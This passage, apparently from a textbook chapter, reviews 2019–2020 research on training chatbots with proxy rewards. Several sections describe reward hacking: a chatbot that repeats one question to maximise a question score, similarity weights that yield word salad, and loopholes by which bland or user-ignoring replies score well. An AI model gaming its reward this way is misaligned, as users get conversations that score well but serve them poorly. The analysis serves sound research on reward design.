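Across the five ordinary chatbots, the correlation between questions and ratings is 0.98. Fitting a straight line gives

$$\text{rating} = 2.01 + 0.025 \times \text{percentage of replies with a question}.$$

If the developer leaves out any one of the five ordinary chatbots, a line fitted to the other four predicts its rating to within 0.15 points. But the formula predicts a rating of 4.5 for F, and users give it 2.0. Including F lowers the correlation from 0.98 to −0.25.

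The developer gets no warning from the test because every chatbot in it asks questions for the same reasons and in similar proportions, while training to maximise the question count produces a chatbot unlike any of them. A straight line makes this worse because it adds the same 0.025 for every extra percentage point, however many questions the chatbot already asks.

Rewarding follow-up questions directly would solve the problem in the example, but a developer would need to detect them. Huang and colleagues built a classifier that was about 87% accurate on questions people had asked, though a policy trained on its score could exploit its mistakes.

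Ghandeharioun and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that extreme similarity, or constant question-asking, could make a chatbot's replies less varied in self-play. They thought the combined score would be harder to exploit because its parts conflict. They advised anyone maximising it to have the chatbot talk to a different chatbot or a fixed copy, since a policy that talks to itself controls both sides of the conversation. These precautions help, but the coefficients are still fitted to ordinary chatbots. Screening rewards by their association with users' upvotes, as Jaques and colleagues later did, would have the same limitation.

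### Turning the features up and down

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tested the matter more directly by changing one feature at a time and having people chat with the results. They didn't use reinforcement learning. To control how often the chatbot asked questions, they labelled its training examples and taught it to produce questions at a requested rate. For most other features they adjusted the choice of words as the chatbot wrote:

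$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w) + \lambda f(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the model's probability for the word $w$, $f(w)$ is the feature and $\lambda$ is its weight. The formula resembles reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. For a single choice of word, the policy that maximises the reward $f$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence has probabilities proportional to $P(w)\, e^{f(w)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives the same formula with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so a large weight corresponds to a weak penalty. The match isn't exact, because See and colleagues searched for high-scoring replies instead of sampling from those probabilities.

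"What makes a good conversation?" (2019) tested 28 chatbot configurations, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. Each crowdworker chatted for six turns, then answered questions such as how much they had enjoyed the conversation, from 1 to 4. The biggest gain came from reducing repetition. In the original chatbot, 47% of two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier turns. Cutting this to under 1% raised average enjoyment from 2.35 to 2.89, compared with 3.31 when people chatted with each other.

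See and colleagues then varied the rate of questions, keeping the control on repetition:

| Replies with a question | Enjoyment | Paying attention to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 |

Users enjoyed the conversation most when 65.7% of the chatbot's replies contained a question, compared with 28.8% in the human conversations used for training. This peak is uncertain because individual ratings varied by about 0.9 points, which gives each average a standard error of nearly 0.09. But there is no sign that more questions always help, and users thought the chatbot paid most attention at a lower rate. Only 11.9% of users said that the chatbot with a question in almost every reply asked too many, so asking them directly about the number of questions would have revealed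 little.

The results for similarity are clearer. See and colleagues again measured it as the cosine between vectors for the user's message and the chatbot's reply, but they used simpler, word-based vectors instead of InferSent's.

| Weight on similarity | Measured similarity | Enjoyment | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.48 | 3.14 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.88 | 3.49 |
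| 10 | 0.67 | 2.39 | 3.16 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.10 | 2.70 |

Enjoyment rose with similarity between the first two rows, then fell as similarity increased further. The total fall of 0.91 is far too large to be chance. A high weight on similarity filled the replies with related words, whether or not they made sense. When a user asked about getting coffee, the chatbot replied, "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

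Before the experiment, the researchers read 100 examples and concluded that a weight of 5 on this feature made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but the crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener than the one with no weight.

Rare words followed the same pattern. A moderate preference for them brought the chatbot to about the human level of rarity and gave an enjoyment score of 2.99. Doubling the weight on rare words lowered the score to 2.40, as the replies often turned into nonsense. Keeping the language fluent might have avoided some of this damage, but the question experiment suggests that fluency alone isn't enough, since the chatbot remained fluent even when nearly every reply contained a question.

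### Conversation length as the goal

Microsoft used a different kind of measure for XiaoIce, a chatbot companion it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as maximising the expected number of conversation turns per session. The paper presents this as the reward in a Markov decision process, although much of the improvement came from developers adding features and seeing what worked.

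XiaoIce's average session rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 by 2016. In the team's own study, human conversations averaged only 9 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) takes the long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives. But the chatbot that repeated a single question showed that a longer conversation isn't necessarily better. Neither account compares session length with users' ratings of the same conversations.

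Zhou and colleagues recognised that a chatbot could inflate the measure with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can prolong the current session but make the user less likely to return. They therefore averaged over one to six months of conversations with millions of active users, and also tracked the number of active users. The second number is important because people who give up on a chatbot are no longer counted in the average. The two can also move separately, as they did between 2016 and 2018, when the average stayed at 23 while the number of active users grew from 150 million to 660 million.

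The measure can also penalise useful behaviour, because sessions get shorter when XiaoIce completes tasks quickly. But Zhou and colleagues kept adding task-completion skills because they expected these to build trust and bring users back over time.

One user in China exchanged 7,151 turns with XiaoIce over 29 hours and 33 minutes. The developers added a 30-minute timeout for each session so that users would take breaks, "for the sake of the user's health".

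## Self-play with a toxicity penalty, 2019

In 2019 Saleh and colleagues turned several of the features that matched users' ratings into rewards, and trained chatbots on them in simulated conversations. They also penalised toxic replies, which they believed nobody had done with reinforcement learning in open-ended conversation before. People then chatted with the trained chatbots and rated them. Penalising toxicity cut swearing by more than two thirds, but users rated the full method about the same as the untrained chatbot. One of the rewards, used alone, produced the chatbot that kept repeating a single question.

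The researchers were interested in companion chatbots for therapy, where a single abusive reply could do serious harm. They considered reinforcement learning better suited to this than labelling training examples, the method See and colleagues had used to control a chatbot's questions. A chatbot that learns from labelled examples can only reproduce associations already in the data. Reinforcement learning can take account of a reply's effect on later turns, and it lets the chatbot try replies that no example contains, though this also allows it to find loopholes in the reward.

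### A manager and a worker

Saleh and colleagues wanted to avoid the credit assignment problem of word-by-word training. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, had chosen a network with separate levels for words and messages, partly so that they could later apply rewards at more than one level. Saleh and colleagues put this idea into practice with the same type of network, VHRED (Variational Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder Decoder). They first trained it by imitation on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. It produces a reply in four steps:

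1. An encoder reads the user's message word by word and condenses it into a vector.
2. A context network, which updates once per message, combines that vector with its summary of the earlier messages.
3. From this summary, the network computes the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws a vector $z$ of 600 numbers from it. This vector represents the coming reply as a whole.
4. A decoder writes the reply one word at a time, using the summary and $z$.

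The random draw in the third step can serve as an action in reinforcement learning, because a different $z$ leads to a different reply. Saleh and colleagues call the part that chooses $z$ the manager and the decoder the worker. These terms come from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an upper level makes a few broad decisions and a lower level fills in the details. Over three replies, the manager makes three decisions and the worker makes up to 90, since each reply can have up to 30 words.

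Their method, Variational Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (VHRL), applies REINFORCE to both levels at once by minimising a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\alpha R^m \ln p_\theta(z \mid s) + \beta R^w \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid z, s)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the sequence of words in the reply. $R^m$ and $R^w$ are the returns for the manager and the worker, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each level learns. A high return makes both the chosen $z$ and the chosen words more probable. If $\alpha$ is zero, only the word-level training remains.

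The manager's update is easiest to see for just one of the 600 numbers. If its distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ln p(z)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 1 and the network draws 0.8. With a return of 1.5 and a step size of 0.1, the mean moves to $0.1 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 = 0.12$, closer to the value that worked well. A return of −1.5 would move it to −0.12.

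The formula allows different rewards for the two levels, but Saleh and colleagues used the same rewards for both. They also trained the whole network together, because they thought it would be hard to train the manager to choose 600 numbers well without a signal from the decoder. In a comparison version, training alternated between the levels, and the worker's updates did not change the manager. Users gave that version a total rating of 12.24 out of 28, compared with 14.49 for joint training.

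### Conversations with a fixed copy

Each practice conversation began with a random sentence from the training data. The chatbot and a copy of itself then took three turns each, making seven messages in all. Saleh and colleagues kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to drift off topic and deteriorate. They kept the copy fixed while the chatbot learned, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues had advised.

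The partner mattered less here than in the experiments that rewarded the bot for how the user felt next. Four of the five rewards are bot-side and the fifth, similarity, is an interaction reward, so none depends on how the partner reacts. In effect, the copy supplied messages for the bot to respond to, and these probably resembled the Reddit conversations the copy had learned from.

### Which scores the manager helped to raise

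Saleh and colleagues compared VHRL with REINFORCE applied only to words. Both methods improved all five scores over the untrained network. They did equally well on sentiment and toxicity, but VHRL did better on repetition and similarity.

The researchers' explanation is that sentiment and toxicity depend mostly on individual words. Training can make a reply more cheerful by raising the probability of "great", or less abusive by lowering the probability of a swear word. Repetition depends on what the chatbot has already said. If it says "I love to travel" twice, only the second use is a fault. Word-level training lowers the probability of every word in the repeated sentence, including "I" and "to", and the chatbot needs many examples to learn that the problem was having said it before. The manager makes one choice for the whole sentence, so a single update can move it away from travel when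 the conversation has already covered that. Similarity to the user's message also depends on the whole reply.

Higher similarity scores did not make the replies seem more relevant to users. When similarity was the only reward, users rated how well the replies related to what they had said at 2.22 out of 7 for VHRL and 2.73 for word-level REINFORCE. The researchers also trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current chatbots, by imitation on the same conversations. Its replies scored higher on similarity than the untrained VHRED's, but users rated them slightly less related, at 2.34 against 2.47. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they are consistent with See and colleagues' finding that increasing similarity can make replies worse.

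### Five rewards and their weights

For their main experiment, Saleh and colleagues combined all five rewards by adding their standardised scores, using the weights below. Higher is better for every score, including toxicity, which enters as a negative number. The last column shows how many standard deviations from average a score must be to change the total by 0.375.

| Reward | What the score measures | Weight | Distance worth 0.375 |
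|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Emoji-based positivity of the reply | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Question | Whether the reply has both a question word and a question mark | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Repetition | Penalty for words used in the chatbot's earlier turns | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning to the user's message | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| Toxicity | Penalty equal to the estimated probability that the reply is toxic | 0.05 | 7.5 |

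The toxicity estimate came from a simple classifier trained on 160,000 online comments, which people had labelled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. Any bias in those labels could carry over into the reward.

In an invented example, a chatbot replies to a user with "What is wrong with you?" The reply's question score is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which adds $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$ to the total. Its toxicity score is 5 standard deviations below average, which subtracts $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$. If the other scores are average, the total is +0.125, so training would make this rude question more probable. The toxicity score would have to be 7.5 standard deviations below average to cancel the reward for asking the question.

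A score that far below average sounds impossible, but it can occur when toxic replies are rare. Suppose that the classifier gave every reply a toxicity probability of either 0 or 1, and that a share $p$ of replies got a 1. A toxic reply would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations below average. If 1.5% of replies were toxic, this would be 8.1, and the penalty of 0.41 would slightly outweigh the reward for the question. If 5% were toxic, it would be only 4.4, and the penalty of 0.22 would not. A real classifier also gives many values between 0 and 1, which changes the figures. A weight of 0.05 therefore doesn't by itself show how strongly the reward discourages abuse, since that also depends on how common abuse was when the researchers standardised the scores.

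The repetition weight had a more predictable effect. A reply with a repetition score just 0.75 below average would lose everything it had gained from the question. Saleh and colleagues report only one set of weights, so it's unclear from their results whether users would have preferred a different balance.

### Less swearing

To check whether a lower toxicity score meant less offensive language, Saleh and colleagues counted swear words in each chatbot's replies to 10,000 test messages. The untrained VHRED swore in about 150 replies (1.5%). Training to reduce toxicity cut that to fewer than 50.

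The swear-word count is a useful check because the reward didn't count swear words directly. But the two measures overlap, since a classifier trained on obscene comments will have learned many of the same words. The count also misses insults without swear words, and replies to ordinary test messages are weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a hostile user.

Two published conversations include hostile messages. In one, a user wrote "you're an idiot", and the chatbot trained only to avoid toxicity replied that it spent a lot of time in its sunroom. It answered the next insult with "i'm sorry you had to go through that." These replies are harmless but make little sense. The toxicity penalty can't correct this, because an irrelevant reply scores as well as a thoughtful one if neither is abusive.

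### Ratings too close to separate

Saleh and colleagues ran two studies, each with 50 crowdworkers. Participants met the chatbots in random order and talked to each about anything they liked for at least three turns. They then rated its quality, fluency, diversity and relatedness from 1 to 7. One study compared ways of training on the combined reward and included the untrained VHRED and the Transformer for reference.

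| Chatbot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Total | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| Untrained VHRED | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer | 2.62 | 4.17 | 3.23 | 2.34 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| VHRL, levels trained separately | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
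| Offline learning from recorded chats | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 | 11.44 |

"Untrained" here means without reinforcement learning. In their conference paper, Saleh and colleagues say VHRL was the only method that improved toxicity, sentiment and the other scores and also raised users' ratings. The evidence for higher ratings is a difference of 0.22 points out of 28, and the paper gives no error estimates.

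In his undergraduate thesis a few months later, *Towards Social and Interpretable Neural Dialog Systems* (Saleh, 2020), the first author gave the ratings' standard errors as 0.2 to 0.3 and concluded that the difference between VHRL and the baselines was not statistically significant. In a similar study with 40 ratings per chatbot, Jaques and colleagues had 95% confidence intervals of about half a point on either side for most ratings. The 0.07 advantage in quality is far smaller than that.

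Saleh estimated that detecting a difference of half a point on one rating would take 145 workers. The number needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.07 would take about 7,400. An analysis that compared each worker's ratings of the two chatbots directly might need fewer, but 50 would still be far too few. The results are compatible with VHRL being slightly better than, the same as, or slightly worse than the untrained chatbot.

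Reducing toxicity without lowering ratings would be valuable to developers who mainly want a polite chatbot, but the study is too small to rule out a drop in ratings. With standard errors this large, the true quality rating could have fallen by half a point without the researchers noticing.

Word-level REINFORCE had a lower total than the untrained chatbot, and Saleh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for making the language less toxic and more positive. Its quality rating was slightly higher, at 2.89, and its relatedness rating was the highest in the study. The total fell because diversity dropped from 4.43 to 3.67. Avoiding repetition carried half the weight in the reward, so training should have protected diversity best. The most likely explanation is that users found the replies similar in ways that a count of repeated words didn't capture.

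The Transformer's poor result is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the model was small and trained only on these 109,000 conversations. Developers now start with much larger models trained on much more text. A standard Transformer also has no vector like $z$ for a manager to choose, so applying VHRL to one would require changing its design.

### The question it kept repeating

The other study tested each reward separately, with and without the manager:

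| Only reward | Total, word-level REINFORCE | Total, VHRL | Chat length, word-level REINFORCE | Chat length, VHRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 | 12.36 | 11.56 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 | 11.02 | 11.12 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 | 10.74 | 11.32 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 | 11.52 | 10.66 |
| Question | 9.80 | 14.14 | 12.98 | 11.68 |

These totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sum of the four published ratings, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the study of the combined reward, the totals match the sums. Totals from the two studies therefore aren't comparable, although the same chatbots come first and last here whether ranked by total or by sum.

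The word-level chatbot that repeated one question got the highest question score but the lowest total rating. VHRL, trained with the same reward, got the highest total, 14.14. This gap is too large to be due to chance. The word-level chatbot's diversity rating was 2.45 and VHRL's was 4.47, a difference at least four times its likely standard error. Their fluency ratings were much closer, at 4.08 and 4.86, because the repeated question was a well-formed sentence.

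The reward gives every question the same score in any context, so it doesn't encourage variety, and word-level training could settle on one question. If one question happens to be slightly more common at first, the chatbot samples it more often, and each sample makes its words more probable, until it eventually displaces the others. VHRL may have avoided this because the manager's random draws kept varying the content of the replies.

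VHRL also scored lower on the question reward. In a published conversation it asked "what do you do for fun?" and then "what do you like to do in your life?", but later replied "i'm in the same boat" without asking anything. Users may have preferred it partly because it had maximised the reward less completely. If so, longer training or a more powerful method could have produced the same failure. Jaques and colleagues also saw a chatbot respond with nothing but questions when it was trained by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each word, so the failure isn't unique to REINFORCE.

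The chatbot that repeated its question also had the longest chats, and Saleh and colleagues don't say why. People tend to answer questions, and some users may have kept trying to get a different response. The result undermines their claim in the other study that VHRL's longer chats were a sign of greater user interest. Across the ten chatbots in the table, the correlation between chat length and total rating is −0.56. Without the chatbot that repeated its question, the correlation is about −0.1, so chat length was almost unrelated to how much users liked the others.

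### Whether combining rewards prevents exploitation

Saleh and colleagues agreed with Ghandeharioun and colleagues that a combined score is harder to exploit than a single feature. Repeating a question raises the question score, for example, but lowers the repetition score.

The ratings offer some support for this, since word-level REINFORCE got a diversity rating of 3.67 with the combined reward and 2.45 when questions were the only reward. But the combined reward also gave questions only a quarter of the weight, so the improvement could come from the conflict with the repetition penalty or from weaker pressure to ask questions. Training with the same rewards in different proportions would have helped to separate these explanations.

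Combining rewards also wasn't necessary for good ratings. VHRL trained only to ask questions scored slightly higher on all four ratings than VHRL trained on the combined reward, by 0.21 to 0.36 points. Different people rated the two chatbots and the gaps are within the margin of error, so this doesn't show that the single reward was better. The results suggest that the training method mattered at least as much as the number of rewards.

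The repetition penalty also misses some repetition because it excludes question words and stop words (very common words such as "do" and "you"). With a typical list of stop words, it counts no words in "What do you do?", so a chatbot could ask that question in every turn without being penalized for repetition. In "What do you do for fun?", it counts only "fun".

Saleh and colleagues considered the toxicity reward harder to exploit than the question reward. No single phrase raises it dramatically, but almost any bland reply, including "I don't know", scores well on it.

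Even without these gaps, a chatbot could score well on the combined reward while ignoring the user. It might ask "What amazing music do you love?" in one turn and "Which wonderful city makes you smile?" in the next. Both are positive, polite, non-repetitive questions, so they satisfy the four rewards that make up 95% of the weight. The other 5% is the similarity score, the only reward that depends on what the user said. The joint loss also has no KL penalty.

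In the slides for their conference talk, Saleh and colleagues suggested replacing REINFORCE with proximal policy optimisation. A more effective method might raise all five scores further, but it could also find replies like these sooner. In his thesis, Saleh acknowledged that a few reward functions can hardly capture social behaviour, and suggested looking for richer signals from users, including their facial expressions, tone of voice and the preferences they reveal as they chat.

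## Learning offline from how users react, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 and 2020 Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on a record of how people had reacted to earlier chatbots. Users sent the trained chatbots more positive messages and laughed more, but rated them well below the chatbot the training had started from. The work's most lasting contribution was its KL penalty, which OpenAI researchers adopted within months and many developers still use.

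### A record instead of live users

Jaques and colleagues thought it too risky for a chatbot to learn from users live, changing its policy after every reaction, because users can teach it to be abusive. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down within about a day in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler.

The researchers instead used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed record of past conversations. Developers can remove abuse from the record before training and test the chatbot before releasing it. They can also reuse the record to train on any new reward that can be calculated from the text alone. Training a chatbot on a new reward took about 30 minutes.

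To build the record, the researchers put more than 40 chatbots with different network designs and training data online and invited people to talk to them. The 2019 study by Jaques and colleagues used 14,232 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and a reply. By 2020 the record had grown to 46,061 exchanges. The researchers removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, which left 45,179.

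But a policy learning offline can't try out a new reply to see how people react. REINFORCE is a poor fit because it learns from the policy's own choices, and the replies in the recorded conversations came from other chatbots. Jaques and colleagues therefore started from Q-learning, which can in principle learn from anyone's conversations.

### Why Q-learning overrates what it hasn't seen

Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after choosing word $a$ in state $s$. For each word in the record, training moves the estimate towards

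$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is any word the chatbot could choose in that state. When a reply is complete, the next state also includes the user's response.

Taking the maximum causes trouble because the network produces an estimate for each of the 20,000 words in its vocabulary, but the record usually shows what happened after only one of them. The other estimates are largely guesses, and the maximum tends to be one that is too high.

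Suppose every possible next word is really worth 0, but the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate would average about 0.7 with eight possible actions, as in a simple video game, and about 2 with 20,000 possible words. The formula then adds this error to the estimate for the previous word, and from there it spreads to earlier words.

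A chatbot that learned live would try the overrated word, receive a lower reward than expected and reduce its estimate, but one that learns from a fixed record can't test the word, so the mistake remains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this mistake extrapolation error. They trained two programs to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same learning method and the same data, which only one of the programs had generated through its own attempts. The other did much worse in every trial. Training on an expert's recorded movements also failed, because the program soon rated movements the expert had never made above those the expert had made.

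### The lowest of five estimates

As one remedy, Jaques and colleagues made the estimates pessimistic. They used dropout, which switches off a random part of a network each time it runs, so that repeated runs give slightly different answers. They ran the network five times for the next state and kept the lowest estimate.

If the record covers a word well, the five estimates might be 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, and the word gets the lowest, 1.9. For an unfamiliar word, they might be 0.5, 1.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0. Their average is slightly higher, but the word gets only 0.5. It is more common to train two separate networks and take the lower estimate, but that needs more memory, and the networks would not have been independent here because both would have started from the same language model.

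The dropout method made little difference on its own. It raised the total rating from 8.70 to 9.38 in the 2020 study and lowered it from 11.91 to 11.07 in the 2019 study, both within the margin of error.

### The KL penalty

The other remedy was to penalise the policy for moving away from the original language model. Let $\tau$ be a sequence of words, $\pi$ the policy and $p$ the original model. Jaques and colleagues maximised

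$$L = \frac{1}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - D_{KL}\big(\pi(\tau) \parallel p(\tau)\big).$$

A larger constant $c$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the policy closer to the original. Multiplying through by $c$ gives the expected reward minus $c$ times the divergence.

To train word by word, the researchers needed to split this objective into a score for each word. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is a sum:

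$$\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log p(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over sequences that the policy produces. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$L = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \left[\frac{r_t}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The term $\log p$ lowers the score of any word to which the original model gives a low probability. This favours realistic language, which the recorded data is also more likely to cover. The term $-\log \pi$ is larger when the policy spreads its probability over several words, so it makes the policy less likely to settle on a single reply.

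For a single choice, the best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(a)\, e^{r(a)/c}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\, e^{r(a)/c},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(a)/c + \log p(a) = \log \pi^*(a) + \log Z$. The objective then becomes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[\log \pi^*(a) + \log Z - \log \pi(a)\big] = \log Z - D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*).$$

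A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy is $\pi^*$, the original probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/c}$ and rescaled.

Suppose the original model gives one reply a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10, with rewards of 0 and 4. Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 2. The first reply then has a weight of $0.90 \times e^0 = 0.90$ and the second a weight of $0.10 \times e^2 = 0.74$. Dividing by their sum of 1.64 gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The second reply becomes much more common, though the first is still slightly more likely. With $c$ at 0.5, the second reply's probability would be above 0.99, and with $c$ at 10 it would be only 0.14. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that a reply with an original probability of zero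 stays at zero, however high its reward.

When later words matter too, the score for a word must include the rewards still to come. Jaques and colleagues tried the penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with a variant called Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smoother function:

$$\Psi(s, a) = \frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s', a')}$$

The original probabilities are already part of $\Psi$, so an improbable word adds little to the sum. Suppose a word has an original probability of 1 in 20,000 and the network overrates it by 4, while all other words are correctly valued at 0. Before discounting, an ordinary maximum would pass on the whole error of 4, while the formula above would pass on about 0.003.

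### Thirty candidate rewards

Users could click an up or down arrow beside each reply. Jaques and colleagues chose among their 30 candidate rewards by checking which ones scored higher on upvoted replies than on downvoted ones.

Upvoted replies did not score higher on conversation length or on specificity, meaning the use of rarer words. In 2019 the researchers had treated conversation length and the number of words the user typed as signs of engagement, and included both among their seven rewards. They dropped both from the final set in 2020. Votes on single replies are an imperfect test of conversation length, since a user voting on the second reply doesn't yet know how long the chat will last, but the result didn't support continuing to reward long chats.

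The final reward combined eight scores:

| Reward | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the user's response | User-side | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's response | User-side | 0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Interaction | 0.15 |
| Words shared with the user's message | Interaction | 0.15 |
| Asking questions | Bot-side | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of the reply | Bot-side | 0.10 |
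| Avoiding repetition across the conversation | Bot-side | 0.15 |
| Avoiding repetition within a reply | Bot-side | 0.15 |

The votes only partly determined which rewards were used. The appendix lists the chatbot's own laughter among the rewards that matched the votes, but the researchers left it out of the final eight. They included question-asking, which isn't on that list, and left out a toxicity score they had also considered. They chose the weights by chatting with the resulting chatbots, and tried only three sets of weights.

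Only a fifth of the reward's weight depends directly on people's reactions, although the aim was to learn from them. Half depends on the chatbot's words alone.

### Happier messages and lower ratings

In 2020 the researchers recruited 80 crowdworkers to talk to the chatbots and collected 40 ratings of each chatbot. The total below adds quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so it can range from 5 to 35. Votes and user-side reward are standardised so that the average is 0. The starting point was VHRED, the same type of network that Saleh and colleagues used.

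| Chatbot | Fluency | Diversity | Total | Votes | User-side reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained VHRED | 3.83 | 4.05 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.88 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 2.73 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.49 | 3.22 | 10.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with lowest of five estimates | 2.15 | 1.60 | 9.38 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
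| Plain Q-learning | 2.85 | 1.15 | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty helped. Plain Q-learning drifted steadily away from the original model and filled every reply to the 30-word limit with near-nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbot produced friendly sentences, and its total user rating was 3.48 points higher. Most of the gain came from diversity and relatedness, while fluency ratings were almost the same.

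No form of training improved on the original chatbot. The best trained version scored 3.85 points lower, a gap about three times its standard error and so very unlikely to be due to chance. The trained chatbots also received fewer net upvotes, even though Jaques and colleagues had chosen the rewards partly because they matched users' votes on individual replies.

Ψ-learning had the highest user-side reward, 0.25, but its total rating was nearly five points below the original's. One reason may be that people return politeness. In a published conversation, the trained chatbot wished the user a great day, and the user answered, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you." A sentiment classifier would score that message as very positive, but it is little evidence of whether the user was enjoying the conversation. The 2019 study had already found that users did not give the highest rating to the chatbot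 that drew the most words from them, and concluded that the rewards were an imperfect proxy for quality.

### A second baseline

The 2020 paper also reports results for a stronger starting chatbot, a VHRED with extra training on emotion and meaning, which had a total rating of 18.59. The best version trained by reinforcement learning scored 14.67, again a drop of nearly four points, and plain Q-learning scored 11.91. The ranking was much the same as before.

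The paper presents this as a replication, but the ratings of the trained chatbots are identical to those in the 2019 study, so this is the earlier experiment, with 90 crowdworkers and the smaller record. The two experiments still support each other, since they used different starting chatbots and somewhat different rewards. The 2019 paper mentioned in a footnote that training had not improved quality ratings over the original model, but didn't give the original model's scores.

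### Whether the penalty beats other offline methods

Jaques and colleagues also claimed an advantage over batch-constrained Q-learning, the remedy Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had proposed. This method uses a model of the data to suggest likely actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It was designed for continuous actions such as a robot's movements, so Jaques and colleagues, with Fujimoto's approval, adapted it to choose among words drawn from the language model. The adapted version's replies were varied but close to random, and they received the lowest fluency rating in the study.

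Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested a different adaptation on nine Atari video games. It excluded any action less than 30% as probable as the most likely one, and it beat every other method in every game. One of those methods was Ψ-learning with the KL penalty, which often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged. The researchers concluded that this method was "not robust to hyper-parameters or varied tasks", though they had done little tuning and thought that more might have kept it stable.

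A chatbot's original model has learned from far more text than the record contains, whereas the Atari programs had to learn theirs from the record itself. The Atari results therefore don't show that the penalty is a poor choice for chatbots, but they suggest that its better results than batch-constrained learning may have depended on which adaptation of that method the researchers used.

### Why the ratings fell

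Jaques and colleagues mainly blamed repetition. The record of conversations was small, and they suspected that the policy had concentrated on the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in it. The trained chatbots did repeat themselves more, and their diversity rating fell from 4.05 to 2.65, the largest drop of any rating.

That drop accounts for 1.40 of the 3.85 points lost. Fluency accounts for another 0.95 and empathy for 0.80, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole loss, unless it also made the replies seem less fluent and caring. The combined reward gave avoiding repetition a weight of 0.30, more than any other quality except similarity, so the training also failed to achieve one of its goals.

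The discount factor may have contributed. Each step is one word, and with a factor of 0.5, a reward ten words later counts for about a thousandth of its value. A reply's effect on the rest of the conversation would therefore have had little influence on training.

The researchers also acknowledged that their rewards probably didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good and suggested looking for rewards that span many turns. More data might reduce the repetition but wouldn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

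### Reactions compared with votes

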